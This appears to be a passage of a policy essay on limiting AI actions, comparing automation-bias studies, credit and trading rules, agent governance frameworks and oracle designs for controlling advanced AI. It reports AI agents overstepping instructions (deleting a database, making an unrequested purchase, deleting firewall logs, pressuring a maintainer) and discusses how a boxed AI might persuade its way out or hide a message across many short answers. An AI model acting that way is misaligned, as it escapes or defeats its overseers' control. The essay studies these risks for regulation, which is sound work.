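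*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) reports how accurately 457 clinicians identified the cause of patients' breathing failure with and without AI. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. When the biased model also highlighted areas of the X-ray to explain its predictions, it still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, which was too close to 11.3 to show that the explanations had helped.

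Both studies used images, which the exemption excludes, and a highlighted X-ray is a poor substitute for written reasons. A closer test is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), in which 44 doctors received written advice from ChatGPT on six cases. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the rest. All 44 had been trained to use AI and were free to ignore the advice. The study is small, but its result is consistent with those of the larger studies.

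The evidence shows that clinicians' review catches too few errors to replace testing the software. An exemption from device regulation removes much of the outside testing on the assumption that review will catch the errors. The evidence doesn't show that clinicians should work without advice. On Jabbour and colleagues' figures for advice without explanations, a hospital would gain more from the advice than it lost as long as the biased model gave it in fewer than about a fifth of cases (2.9/(2.9 + 11.3) ≈ 0.20).

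Relying on AI may also make people worse at the work they are meant to review. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may explain part of the fall. CISA and its partners expect a similar loss of skill among plant operators.

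### Credit and dismissal

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as a bank refusing a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Companies that violate the article can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

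Article 22 of the GDPR restricts certain decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In their guidelines on the article, European data protection authorities count human involvement only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. Under this reading, a company cannot avoid the restriction by having an employee simply click "accept" on each result.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scored people on how likely they were to repay their debts, and banks then decided whether to lend. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The European test therefore depends on how far people rely on the output, whereas the American exemption for medical software depends on whether the software is intended to allow review. The experiments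 on clinicians support the European test, although measuring reliance is harder than checking a product description for the intended use.

In September 2026, California adopted a law that bars employers from firing workers solely on an AI system's decision. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, as too sweeping. If an employer relied primarily on an automated system to dismiss someone, SB 7 would have required a human reviewer to gather and consider other relevant information. Such a requirement is useful because it gives the reviewer something to compare with the system's output. A manager has little reason to reject a low productivity score without also knowing, for example, that the worker was on sick leave.

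*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Green would require an agency to show that human oversight works in a particular use before relying on it. Employers could test their managers' oversight by inserting a few known errors into the recommendations and counting how many the managers catch.

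### Stock markets

Trading is too fast for a person to review every order, so the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires automated limits on orders. Its Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to a market. Before an order reaches the exchange, the broker's software must block it if it exceeds preset credit or capital limits, or if it appears erroneous because of its price or size or because it duplicates an earlier order. The broker must control these checks itself and generally cannot leave them to the customer whose orders they restrict.

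The SEC lets each broker set the amounts of its own limits, which must be reasonable for its business. The rule is binding and applies equally to a person, a simple program or a language model, so regulators don't have to decide what counts as AI before they enforce it.

On 1 August 2012, a faulty update caused the trading system of Knight Capital, a large US broker, to send more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any software that could stop new orders. The SEC fined the firm $12 million the following year, in its first case under the market access rule.

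## How do rules for AI agents and general-purpose models limit their actions?

The SEC's rule works because every order passes through a broker before it reaches an exchange. A general-purpose model has no comparable checkpoint. The company that trains it doesn't know whether a customer will connect it to a calendar, a bank account or a dosing pump, and the customer can add more tools later. The model has no fixed action space because whoever deploys it supplies most of its tools. A rule that binds only the developer doesn't cover the deployers, who decide which actions are available, and extending the rule to them would mean regulating thousands of organisations.

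Other companies may sit between the two. The water utility might rent its model through a cloud platform, buy the agent software from a second company and get the connector to its pumps from a third. The connector's maker decides which functions exist, and the utility chooses which to switch on.

Governments have addressed different parts of this chain. Version 1.5 of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published on 20 May 2026, is for organisations that deploy agents. In the same month, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* gave advice on behalf of six agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how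 developers of the most powerful models can comply with part of it.

| Rule | Whom it addresses | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them | Guidance |
| Five Eyes guidance | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents | Guidance |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly the system's provider, with some duties for the deployer | Law, from December 2027 at the earliest |
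| AI Act, general-purpose models | The model's developer | Law since August 2025 |
| Code of Practice | Developers who sign it | Voluntary way to show compliance |

### Singapore's framework

IMDA defines an agent's "action-space" as the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. This is almost the same as A. IMDA defines autonomy more broadly than usual, to include both how far a person is involved and how freely the agent can plan its own steps. An agent that follows a detailed written procedure therefore has little autonomy, even when nobody is watching it.

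In the framework's risk assessment, the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions affect how bad a failure would be, while its autonomy affects how likely one is. In much the same way, the utility's dose cap limits the harm from a failure, and the engineer's approval makes a failure less likely. Access to outside systems affects both severity and likelihood, because an agent with a web browser can leak data and can also read an attacker's instructions.

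IMDA advises organisations to apply least privilege, make the agent follow a set procedure where one exists, and contain damage by running risky work in a closed environment and preparing a way to take the agent offline. It also advises them to prefer limits that software enforces to instructions in a prompt. Users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. This rule would have covered the gym booking assistant if the gym's software had enforced it.

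The software should get a person's approval before taking an action that is high-stakes, irreversible, or unusual (such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median). If nobody is available, it should refuse the action.

The clearest example in the framework comes from Dayos, an automation company that replaced its own IT help desk software with an agent. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review every step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to fix it. It doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

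The classification is reliable only if those three questions are answered correctly. Dayos puts access requests in the first group because it considers them fully reversible. Staff can withdraw access later, but they can't recall files that the wrong person has already copied.

The framework hardly covers physical systems. IMDA mentions "controlling devices" as one thing a tool can do, but the risks and company examples mostly concern data, software and payments. The utility could apply the advice on irreversible actions to its pumps, but the framework has no guidance on how long a pump can safely wait for approval or what it should do in the meantime.

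### The Five Eyes guidance

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners are stricter, recommending that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest that, before giving an agent a repetitive task, organisations ask whether the task could be simplified or dropped.

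Read literally, this advice would keep the utility's agent away from pumps, payments and customer records. Yet much of the document explains how to secure agents with far more power. For example, it recommends that high-stakes actions require both a person's approval and agreement among several agents. It also notes that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence. The low-risk rule is probably meant for the present, since the agencies want caution until security practices and standards mature. The stronger controls can help organisations that give agents riskier work anyway, and can stop an agent with a low-risk job from gradually taking on a riskier one.

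The guidance uses the term "action space" in its advice on gradual deployment. It recommends that organisations start with restricted interfaces or a sandbox, widen the agent's access as evidence accumulates, and narrow it again after failures. Singapore's Government Technology Agency did something similar with coding assistants, according to IMDA. In October 2025, it gave them only to its own staff, kept them away from critical systems and blocked connections to outside tools. It has since begun to extend access to other agencies.

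One of the guidance's scenarios shows why limiting an agent to a sensible list of tools isn't enough. A company lets an agent install software patches and gives it write access to every file on its computers. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs" at the same time. The agent does both, deleting the record of who has tried to get into the network. The agent had permission to delete the logs even though the employee didn't, and nothing checked the employee's permissions against the agent's. Security engineers call an agent in this position a confused deputy.

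The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise checking the requester's identity and authority at every call, because a check made only at start-up can leave an old permission in place for an attacker to exploit. They also recommend preventing agents from changing their own privileges and having the people who design or run a system, never the agent, decide which actions need approval.

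For operational technology, the guidance refers readers to the principles that CISA and its partners published in December 2025, so neither of the May 2026 documents adds a rule for equipment such as pumps and valves. Both documents are guidance, and ignoring them is not in itself illegal.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems by use. It bans a short list of practices, including some forms of manipulation, and sets extensive requirements for high-risk systems. Chatbots and some other systems must meet transparency rules, and few rules apply to the rest.

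A system's class depends mainly on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in the instructions and sales material. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including use as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Intended purpose is a rough substitute for the action space. The recitals of the Act as adopted in 2024 give water pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component, although a monitor may only read data (level 2). An agent that pays suppliers is at level 4, but ordinary purchasing isn't on the list. The recitals also describe safety components as parts that a system can function without, so the utility could argue that its dosing controller is essential to the plant and falls outside the entry. A regulator could reply that the Act's definition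 includes components whose failure endangers people's health, which seems the better reading for a chlorine pump.

A system used for an Annex III purpose can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a person's assessment. The exemption depends on how much the system influences decisions, so a provider can't rely on it just because the system has few tools.

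Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. If the utility bought an office assistant and turned it into a safety component for the pumps, the utility would have to manage the risks, write the technical documentation and show that the system complied. This rule puts the burden on the party that added the tool, but it works only if the utility or someone else notices that the utility has become a provider.

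Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties mostly limit autonomy and leave A unchanged. Article 14 doesn't generally require approval of each action or set a maximum number of actions between reviews. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. At the waterworks, a stop button would prevent further bad doses but couldn't remove one already in the water.

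None of the high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

### The Code of Practice

A separate part of the AI Act sets rules for developers of general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Developers of models with systemic risk, meaning risk that could spread widely through the economy and society, must assess and reduce that risk.

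The safety chapter of the Code of Practice includes a model's affordances among the sources of systemic risk, alongside its capabilities and its propensities, or behavioural tendencies. Affordances include access to tools and to physical systems such as critical infrastructure. A developer that signs the code therefore has to consider what its model could do once connected to such systems, even if the model can only produce text when it is released.

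The code requires developers to assess a model's affordances but sets no fixed limit on them. A developer can decide whether its own product includes a browser or can run programs, but it has to guess what customers will connect to the model later. If it publishes the model's weights, it may never learn what they connected.

The code lists loss of control as one of its systemic risks and describes it as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues point out that this wording could cover quite ordinary failures. In one case from 2025, an AI system deleted a whole database after its user told it not to change the code. In another, OpenAI's agent Operator bought a product when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

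Stix and colleagues argue against reading the code so broadly, because a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Their reading seems right, but it means a developer could comply with this part of the code while its agents regularly overstepped their instructions in small ways. Preventing those failures would then depend on deployers, most of whom have only guidance to follow.

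### Three proposals for going further

In his Senate testimony, Bengio proposed limiting the ability of highly capable systems to act in the world, for example through the internet or specialised tools. He thought it would be hard to guarantee that a superhuman system with internet access and a bank account couldn't copy itself to other computers, earn money by fraud or pay people to carry out tasks.

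Some of Bengio's measures would change an AI system's surroundings instead of the system itself. For example, he wanted every social media and email account to belong to a person who had registered with identification, which would make it harder for an AI system to take over large numbers of accounts. But he did not say which actions the limits should cover or how capable a system must be before they apply. A regulator would need some test of capability before it could apply the limits.

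Stix and colleagues try to avoid that problem by looking outside the model, at its deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is what the system is used for and where. It is high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and if complexity or lack of time would let the harm spread before anyone could stop it. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research.

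At the utility, an assessor would first ask whether a wrong dose or a false reading could cause failures in other systems, and then whether the task needs pump control at all. If it does, the assessor would consider everything the pump controls make possible and cut the permissions to the minimum. Stix and colleagues recommend repeating the review at set intervals and whenever the risk changes, so a new tool should trigger another review. They would refuse deployment for a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the benefits and safeguards.

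The word "necessary" is the weak point, because the deployer defines the task and can widen it to justify almost any permission. An agent that only advises the duty engineer doesn't need pump control, but the utility could make pump control necessary by changing the task to running the plant overnight without her. A regulator would then have to judge whether the utility should be pursuing that task at all, and the framework sets no threshold for that decision.

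The third proposal limits how long an agent may act without a person. Osogami calls an action sequence "acceptable" if it carries a low risk of an irreversible global catastrophe and "strongly acceptable" if the risk is very low. In its simplest form, the criterion is:

a sequence of T actions is acceptable if there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions are strongly acceptable, whatever state the world was in at the start.

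An agent could then take T actions in a row before it had to involve a person. Once experience showed that runs of T actions were also strongly acceptable, the limit could rise to T + 1. Osogami compares this to the reasoning behind training thresholds, where long experience with models trained on 10²⁴ operations would support allowing 10²⁵.

A developer or deployer would send the regulator a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit on sequence length and how to count towards it, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The regulator would then decide whether to allow the deployment.

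### Could a regulator apply the sequence rule?

If the utility applied for a limit of 50 doses, the engineer would have to review the agent's work four times a day, since the pumps receive 200 doses a day. This is much less work than approving every dose, and an inspector could confirm the reviews from the logs.

The evidence is much harder to provide. If the regulator wants 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a million causes a disaster, it needs a number of clean runs n such that

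(1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which gives about 3 million. At four runs a day, the utility would need about 2,000 years. A popular coding agent could collect that many runs quickly, but only by using the public as test subjects, and the work would start again each time the limit rose by one. Even 3 million clean runs would show only that the sequences the agent tended to choose were safe. The criterion refers to all sequences, including those that an attacker might get it to choose.

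Actions are also hard to count. A single tool call may run a script containing a thousand commands. Osogami suggests counting only actions with real effects, such as calls to outside software, and leaves the developer to propose the details. The utility could define one action as "carry out today's dosing schedule", and all 200 doses would count as one step of its allowance. The regulator would need its own definition for each kind of tool.

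A limit on length also doesn't prevent harm from short sequences. The utility's model left the North reservoir poorly protected for a week with only three actions, all of them permitted. Osogami assumes that evidence about shorter sequences would already have exposed such a combination, but the evidence requirement is the hardest part to meet. The rule also achieves little if the engineer clicks "continue" after every 50 doses without looking, because the count restarts each time.

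Osogami suggests that the agent could track its own actions and shut down when it reaches the limit, but acknowledges that how to make agents stop reliably is an open question. A counter in the permission check would be safer because the model couldn't miscount or ignore it.

So a regulator could not apply the criterion as written. It could apply a simpler version that requires every deployer to declare the agent's permitted actions and limits how many consequential actions the agent can take between reviews. The regulator would have to set that limit by judgement, as with a speed limit, and revise it as it learned from accidents and experience.

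### Actions, capabilities or computing power?

The usual alternative is to regulate the model itself, based on the computing power used to train it or on what tests show it can do.

| Basis of the rule | What an inspector can observe | What happens when a deployer adds a tool | Who can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | An estimate from the size of the model and its training data | The model's classification usually stays the same | The developer or a regulator with access to its records |
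| Capability | Test results, which can reveal an ability but not rule one out | Earlier results may no longer apply | The developer or outside testers with access to the model |
| Actions | The tools, permissions and logs of one deployment | The rule covers the new action if someone reports or finds it | The deployer or an inspector with access to its systems |

Training compute is the easiest to measure. Osogami uses a common rule of thumb, 6ND, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D the amount of training data in tokens, or pieces of text. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about

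6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 4 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is above the EU threshold. Few companies can afford training on this scale, so a regulator can deal with each of them individually.

But training compute doesn't measure how a model is used. The utility's model has the same training compute whether it answers questions or runs the pumps. Training compute also doesn't account for abilities that come from computation after training, when a model spends longer reasoning about a problem or several copies work on it together. Osogami considers the existing thresholds arbitrary, but would keep training compute as one part of a wider set of rules. The AI Act already allows some flexibility, because the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. It may consider factors such as the model's autonomy and the tools the model can access.

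Capability tests come closer to measuring what regulators care about, but they're harder to standardise. In 2025, a model met one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, while a Google DeepMind threshold depended on whether AI had substantially accelerated AI development. Stix and colleagues cite both and note that such thresholds don't account for several moderate abilities combining into a dangerous one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that agents may also behave differently during an evaluation.

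An inspector can read an agent's permissions and try a few forbidden commands. But they would have to repeat this for every deployment, and there are far more deployments than models. IMDA advises organisations to start a review whenever someone modifies a tool, but this relies on organisations to report on themselves. Regulators could reduce the burden by inspecting only level 5 systems and level 4 systems whose mistakes would be serious, and by requiring their deployers to keep logs that the agent can't alter.

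Rules on actions work best where the deployment is known and the dangerous actions are few, as at a waterworks. They work poorly for a general assistant with a browser, because its possible actions change with every website it visits. The developer of such an assistant can test the model and build in limits better than the customer can, and compute or capability is a reasonable basis for deciding which developers must do so. A rule could also combine controls on models and actions by requiring stronger evidence about a model before anyone connects it to critical equipment. This would be a practical version of Bengio's proposal, although regulators would still have to choose the tests.

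Capability also matters because, as Stix and colleagues warn, more advanced systems might persuade people to give them additional affordances and permissions, or find their own way around the limits. A restriction that works on today's models might therefore fail on a later one, even if both started with the same tools and permissions on the inspector's list.

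## Is a system that can only communicate safe?

If a regulator barred the utility's model from using any tools, the model would drop to level 1 and could only answer the duty engineer's questions. Researchers call such a system an oracle. People would benefit from its knowledge while keeping control of the valves and bank accounts.

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined ways of controlling an oracle that might be far more intelligent than people. They concluded that such an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but could still be dangerous. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared oracles with systems that carry out commands and systems that pursue open-ended goals.

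### Three premises

The argument for oracles rests on three premises:

1. The system can only give answers.
2. An answer does nothing until a person acts on it.
3. People can decline to act.

If all three are true, the system can't cause harm unless a person chooses to act on what it wrote.

The first premise no longer holds if the utility adds software that passes the model's answers to the pumps. Engineers can test for such connections. Even if they find none, the system can still affect the world through its answers, as *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) points out.

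The second premise is nearly true, but leaked secrets are one exception. If a chatbot tells a caller which residents haven't paid their water bills, those residents have lost their privacy whatever the caller does next.

People can decline to act on an answer, but they need a reason to do so. The doctors who received faulty advice from ChatGPT were free to ignore it, but their diagnoses still got worse. The person who decides whether to act may also not be the one who is harmed, as when the gym's booking assistant removed another customer from the waiting list.

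The best-known tests of the third premise are the AI-box games organised by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. One player pretends to be a confined AI and types messages to a gatekeeper, who tries not to let it out. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention in a footnote that the player in the AI's role won surprisingly often.

The games are weak evidence. There were only a handful, all between human volunteers, and a gatekeeper who gave in lost a bet at most. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can tell what worked. The results suggest that a skilled talker can sometimes persuade someone determined to refuse, but they don't show how often an AI system could persuade a trained operator with a real plant to protect. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute described a case in which a software maintainer resisted pressure from an AI agent.

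### Four routes from text to harm

The box games are about persuasion, or changing what people believe or do by communicating with them. The utility's model might convince the engineer that the cap on the dose is dangerous and that she should remove it. Armstrong and O'Rourke list feigned benevolence, blackmail and bribery among the methods a very capable oracle could use. They also suggest that weak versions of such a system already exist, for example news services that keep readers by reinforcing their opinions.

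Someone who already wants to do harm may lack only information, which a system that can only communicate could provide. For example, a person who asks how to break into an industrial plant's control network doesn't need to be persuaded to use the answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that even the question-answering system it proposes could help people design biological weapons or write propaganda.

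In *Re: Passive AI*, a message to an online mailing list, Bostrom was less worried about careless users. He wrote that an unwise person might ask the system dangerous questions, but without it would presumably build an unsafe, world-transforming AI directly. That comparison may hold for the few organisations that could build such an AI, but not for a public chatbot, since hardly any of its users could do so.

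Advice can also do damage because nobody reads it closely. Suppose the engineer asks for a script to tidy the sensor records and runs it on the plant's computer without reading it. If one line is wrong, she could lose the records, just as if the model had run the script itself. The model didn't need to persuade her, because she had decided to trust it before it answered. When people run a system's code unread, the system can in practice run anything they have permission to run.

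Finally, a prediction can change the event it predicts, an effect that Perdomo and colleagues named performative prediction in 2020. Suppose the model forecasts a water shortage on Saturday and the utility publishes the forecast. Residents who trust the utility fill their baths on Friday night, and the reservoir runs low. If the model had forecast a normal weekend, residents would not have filled their baths, and that forecast would also have come true.

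Both forecasts are accurate, so a reward for accuracy doesn't determine which one the model gives. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a system trained only to predict could then, in effect, choose between futures. If its training rewarded long-term accuracy, it could also learn to give answers that make the world easier to predict.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give a numerical example. A company will make a profit of F if nobody sees a prediction. If the oracle publishes a prediction o, customers and investors react, and the profit becomes

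0.7F + 0.6o.

Suppose the company would make a profit F of 6 without a prediction. If the oracle predicts 6, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the prediction is wrong. A prediction o is accurate only if o = 0.7F + 0.6o, which gives o = 1.75F, or 10.5. The accurate prediction is therefore 75% higher than F.

Other predictions prevent the events they describe. If the model predicts that chlorine will fall below the safe level by Friday, the engineer raises the dose and the prediction turns out false. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want this kind of self-negating prophecy.

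Only one of these four routes, the model talking the engineer out of the cap, requires persuasion. Teaching staff to resist persuasion would do little about a willing attacker, a script nobody reads or a forecast that residents already trust.

### A million listeners

A simple model covers most of these cases. Let Aᵢ be the set of actions open to listener i. Let pᵢ(a) be the chance that a message leads that listener to take action a, and hᵢ(a) the harm if they do. Then

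expected harm = Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a) × hᵢ(a),

where the sums run over all listeners and over all the actions in each listener's Aᵢ. Actions that people would have taken anyway don't count, so an attacker who could have found the same instructions in a library adds little to the total.

Suppose a chatbot gives a million people the same bad advice and 0.01% of them follow it. The third premise holds for almost everyone, since 999,900 people don't follow the advice. But the other 100 do, and if each causes one unit of harm, the total is 100 units.

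Now suppose the utility's model gives bad advice to a single engineer. She is careful, so there is only a 1% chance that she follows it, but if she does, the overdosed water does 10,000 units of harm. The expected harm is again 100. The model can cause this harm without access to the pumps because the engineer has access. The harm a system can do by communicating therefore depends on its listeners' action spaces, and an oracle in a control room calls for more caution than the same oracle in a school library.

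A chatbot's audience may also include other AI systems. If an AI agent with a bank account reads the chatbot's public posts, the agent's payment tool should be counted as part of what the chatbot can act through. The chatbot is then no longer strictly communication-only, and its developer might never find out.

The formula treats each listener's harm as separate, but it isn't always. If 20,000 households filled their baths on the same evening, they might empty a reservoir that a hundred households would not noticeably affect. When the harm depends on how many people act together, someone has to estimate their combined effect.

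### Choosing which options people see

A system can influence a decision without making any false claim, by controlling which options the decision-maker sees. *Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026), a paper from the AI laboratory of the bank Santander, calls this selection power. The term covers generating the options, choosing which ones to show and framing the reasons for each.

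Suppose the chlorine reading falls and the engineer asks what she could do. The model offers three options: raise the dose, flush the pipes or wait an hour. All three are permitted and accurately described, but the model leaves out the right option, which is to check whether the sensor is faulty. Although the engineer has full authority over the decision, she can't choose that option unless she thinks of it herself. A permission check wouldn't catch the omission, because it applies only to the action she picks.

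de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz would take most of this power away from the model. In their design:

1. Ordinary software draws up a long list of candidates, and the model can't add or remove any.
2. The model scores each candidate and writes reasons for and against it.
3. Separate software removes candidates that break the rules or score too low, keeps some variety among the rest, and picks the final few partly by lottery.
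4. A last check blocks any option that lacks a reason on both sides, and shuffles the order.

The lottery's random numbers are fixed before the scoring starts but stay hidden until it ends, so the model can't adjust its scores to suit them.

The design was tested against five types of attack on 15 tasks in fraud detection, payments monitoring and business reviews. An attack counted as successful if it biased what the system displayed without triggering a block. With every safeguard switched on, 45.3% of attacks still succeeded. Averaged over all the versions tested, attempts to influence the order never succeeded, attempts to slant the reasons succeeded 30.0% of the time, and attempts to inflate the scores of favoured candidates succeeded 83.3% of the time. Tightening the rules on risk or disclosure stopped every attack, but only because the system then displayed nothing.

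The researchers consider the design a success because no candidate was certain to appear. That is a low standard for a bank or a waterworks. The tests measured what the system displayed rather than what people then chose, so they don't show how much a slanted list changes decisions. Separating the list from the scoring is still useful. For low chlorine, the utility could keep a printed checklist that begins with the sensor and have the model comment on each item.

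### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed two oracles that they argue would be safe even if the system were extremely intelligent and wanted to escape. They assume that at least one possible answer would lead readers to release the system, and that being released would give it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would give that answer.

Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads. At the utility, it could forecast Friday's chlorine level as follows:

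1. The engineer asks for the level at the North reservoir on Friday.
2. The oracle produces an answer, o.
3. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer. Say this happens once in 100 questions.
4. In the other 99 cases, the software gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down. Only then does the engineer read the answer.
5. If the draw hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits until Friday, measures the true level F and gives the oracle a reward based on how close o was.

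The oracle gets no reward for tricking the engineer into releasing it, because every answer she reads has a reward of zero. It can get a reward only when its answer is hidden from her, so its best strategy is to predict as well as it can.

The reward in a hidden case could be −(F − o)², which penalises large errors more than small ones. Let E be the event that the answer stays hidden. The expected penalty is then

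E[(F − o)² | E] = Var(F | E) + (E[F | E] − o)².

The variance doesn't depend on o, because a forecast that nobody reads can't affect the chlorine level. The oracle can reduce only the second term, and it does so by setting o equal to E[F | E], the expected level if nobody reads the forecast.

This works well for warnings. If chlorine would fall to 0.4 on Friday without intervention, the oracle predicts 0.4, and the engineer raises the dose. Friday's level is then 1.0, but the prediction was still correct because it described what would happen if no one intervened.

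It suits other questions less well. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies whose customers reacted to the forecasts. Its error fell to zero when the answers were hidden, but not when they were published. It kept predicting 6 for a company that made 7.8 once customers had seen the forecast, and 7.8 is the figure an investor would want. As *Contest: $1,000 for good questions to ask to an Oracle AI* acknowledges, the answer may describe a world that its readers don't live in.

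The design also requires that some answers actually stay hidden. One warning in 100 never reaches the engineer, and she can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then base its answer on what people would do after reading the second's answer. The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so 1,000 training examples would take about 100,000 questions. A question such as "Will this treatment work?" is useful only if someone gives the treatment and measures the result even when the answer stays hidden. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant that hides answers only inside the system's model of the world, so no real warning is withheld.

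The safety argument holds only if the system pursues nothing beyond its reward for the current question and the automatic scoring cannot be manipulated. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* doubts that ordinary training would produce an oracle that ignores the effects of its answers, and reports that nobody yet knows how to make this more likely. It still considers counterfactual oracles potentially much safer than ordinary ones, though the versions researchers know how to build are less safe than some they don't know how to build. A participant in the online discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* also finds it unclear whether the design removes all manipulation.

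Even if the incentives work perfectly, they only remove a reason to manipulate the reader. They don't stop someone from misusing a true answer.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits how much the oracle can communicate. Before asking a question, its operators write a list of allowed answers and make sure that none of them could lead to its release. The oracle then picks one.

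A choice among n answers carries log₂ n bits of information, so a choice among eight carries 3 bits. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries roughly one bit per character. A 1,000-word reply has about 6,000 characters, so by that estimate it carries about 6,000 bits, and there are about 2^6000, or 10^1806, possible replies. The engineer can think through eight answers before she asks, but nobody could check every possible 1,000-word reply for one that might fool her.

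The number of bits in an answer doesn't measure how much harm it can do. A false yes to "Is the water safe to drink?" is only one bit, but it could poison a town. Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers prevents it from making an elaborate argument, but the engineer still has to consider what would happen if each answer were wrong.

Many short answers can also carry a long message between them. If the model chose one of eight doses 200 times a day, it would send 600 bits a day, and in ten days it would send as much information as a 1,000-word letter. Armstrong and O'Rourke would therefore reward the oracle for one question at a time, so that it gains nothing from spreading a plan over many answers.

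They see the same danger in using several oracles. Suppose operators consider any message of up to 5 bits safe, but need a 10-bit answer. They might ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. This is not a problem if they can check the first half before asking for the second. Otherwise, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

A low-bandwidth oracle's predictions can still be self-fulfilling, because people read its answers. If it predicts which share will rise most this week, investors may buy that share and make the prediction true. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer doesn't depend on whether anyone hears it.

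Some answers have no obvious test. If the oracle recommends a research project and a foundation funds it, the foundation can't know how the alternatives would have turned out. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding one of the alternatives, picked at random, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The judges can use their own opinion of what counts as better, so the method works for goals that nobody can define precisely, but the foundation has to fund twice as many projects.

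Both designs give up most of what people use chatbots for. *Contest* notes that users couldn't ask whatever they liked or hold a long discussion to clarify what they meant. The engineer could get a forecast or a choice from a list, but she couldn't ask the model to explain an unfamiliar fault.

### Scientist AI

The Scientist AI that Bengio and 12 colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* is a newer kind of oracle, meant to answer almost any question. It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives each a probability. An inference machine then uses those theories to estimate the probability that Y, a possible answer to a question X, is true given X. At the utility, if X were the latest readings and repair records and Y were the statement "the North sensor is faulty", the output might be 0.85.

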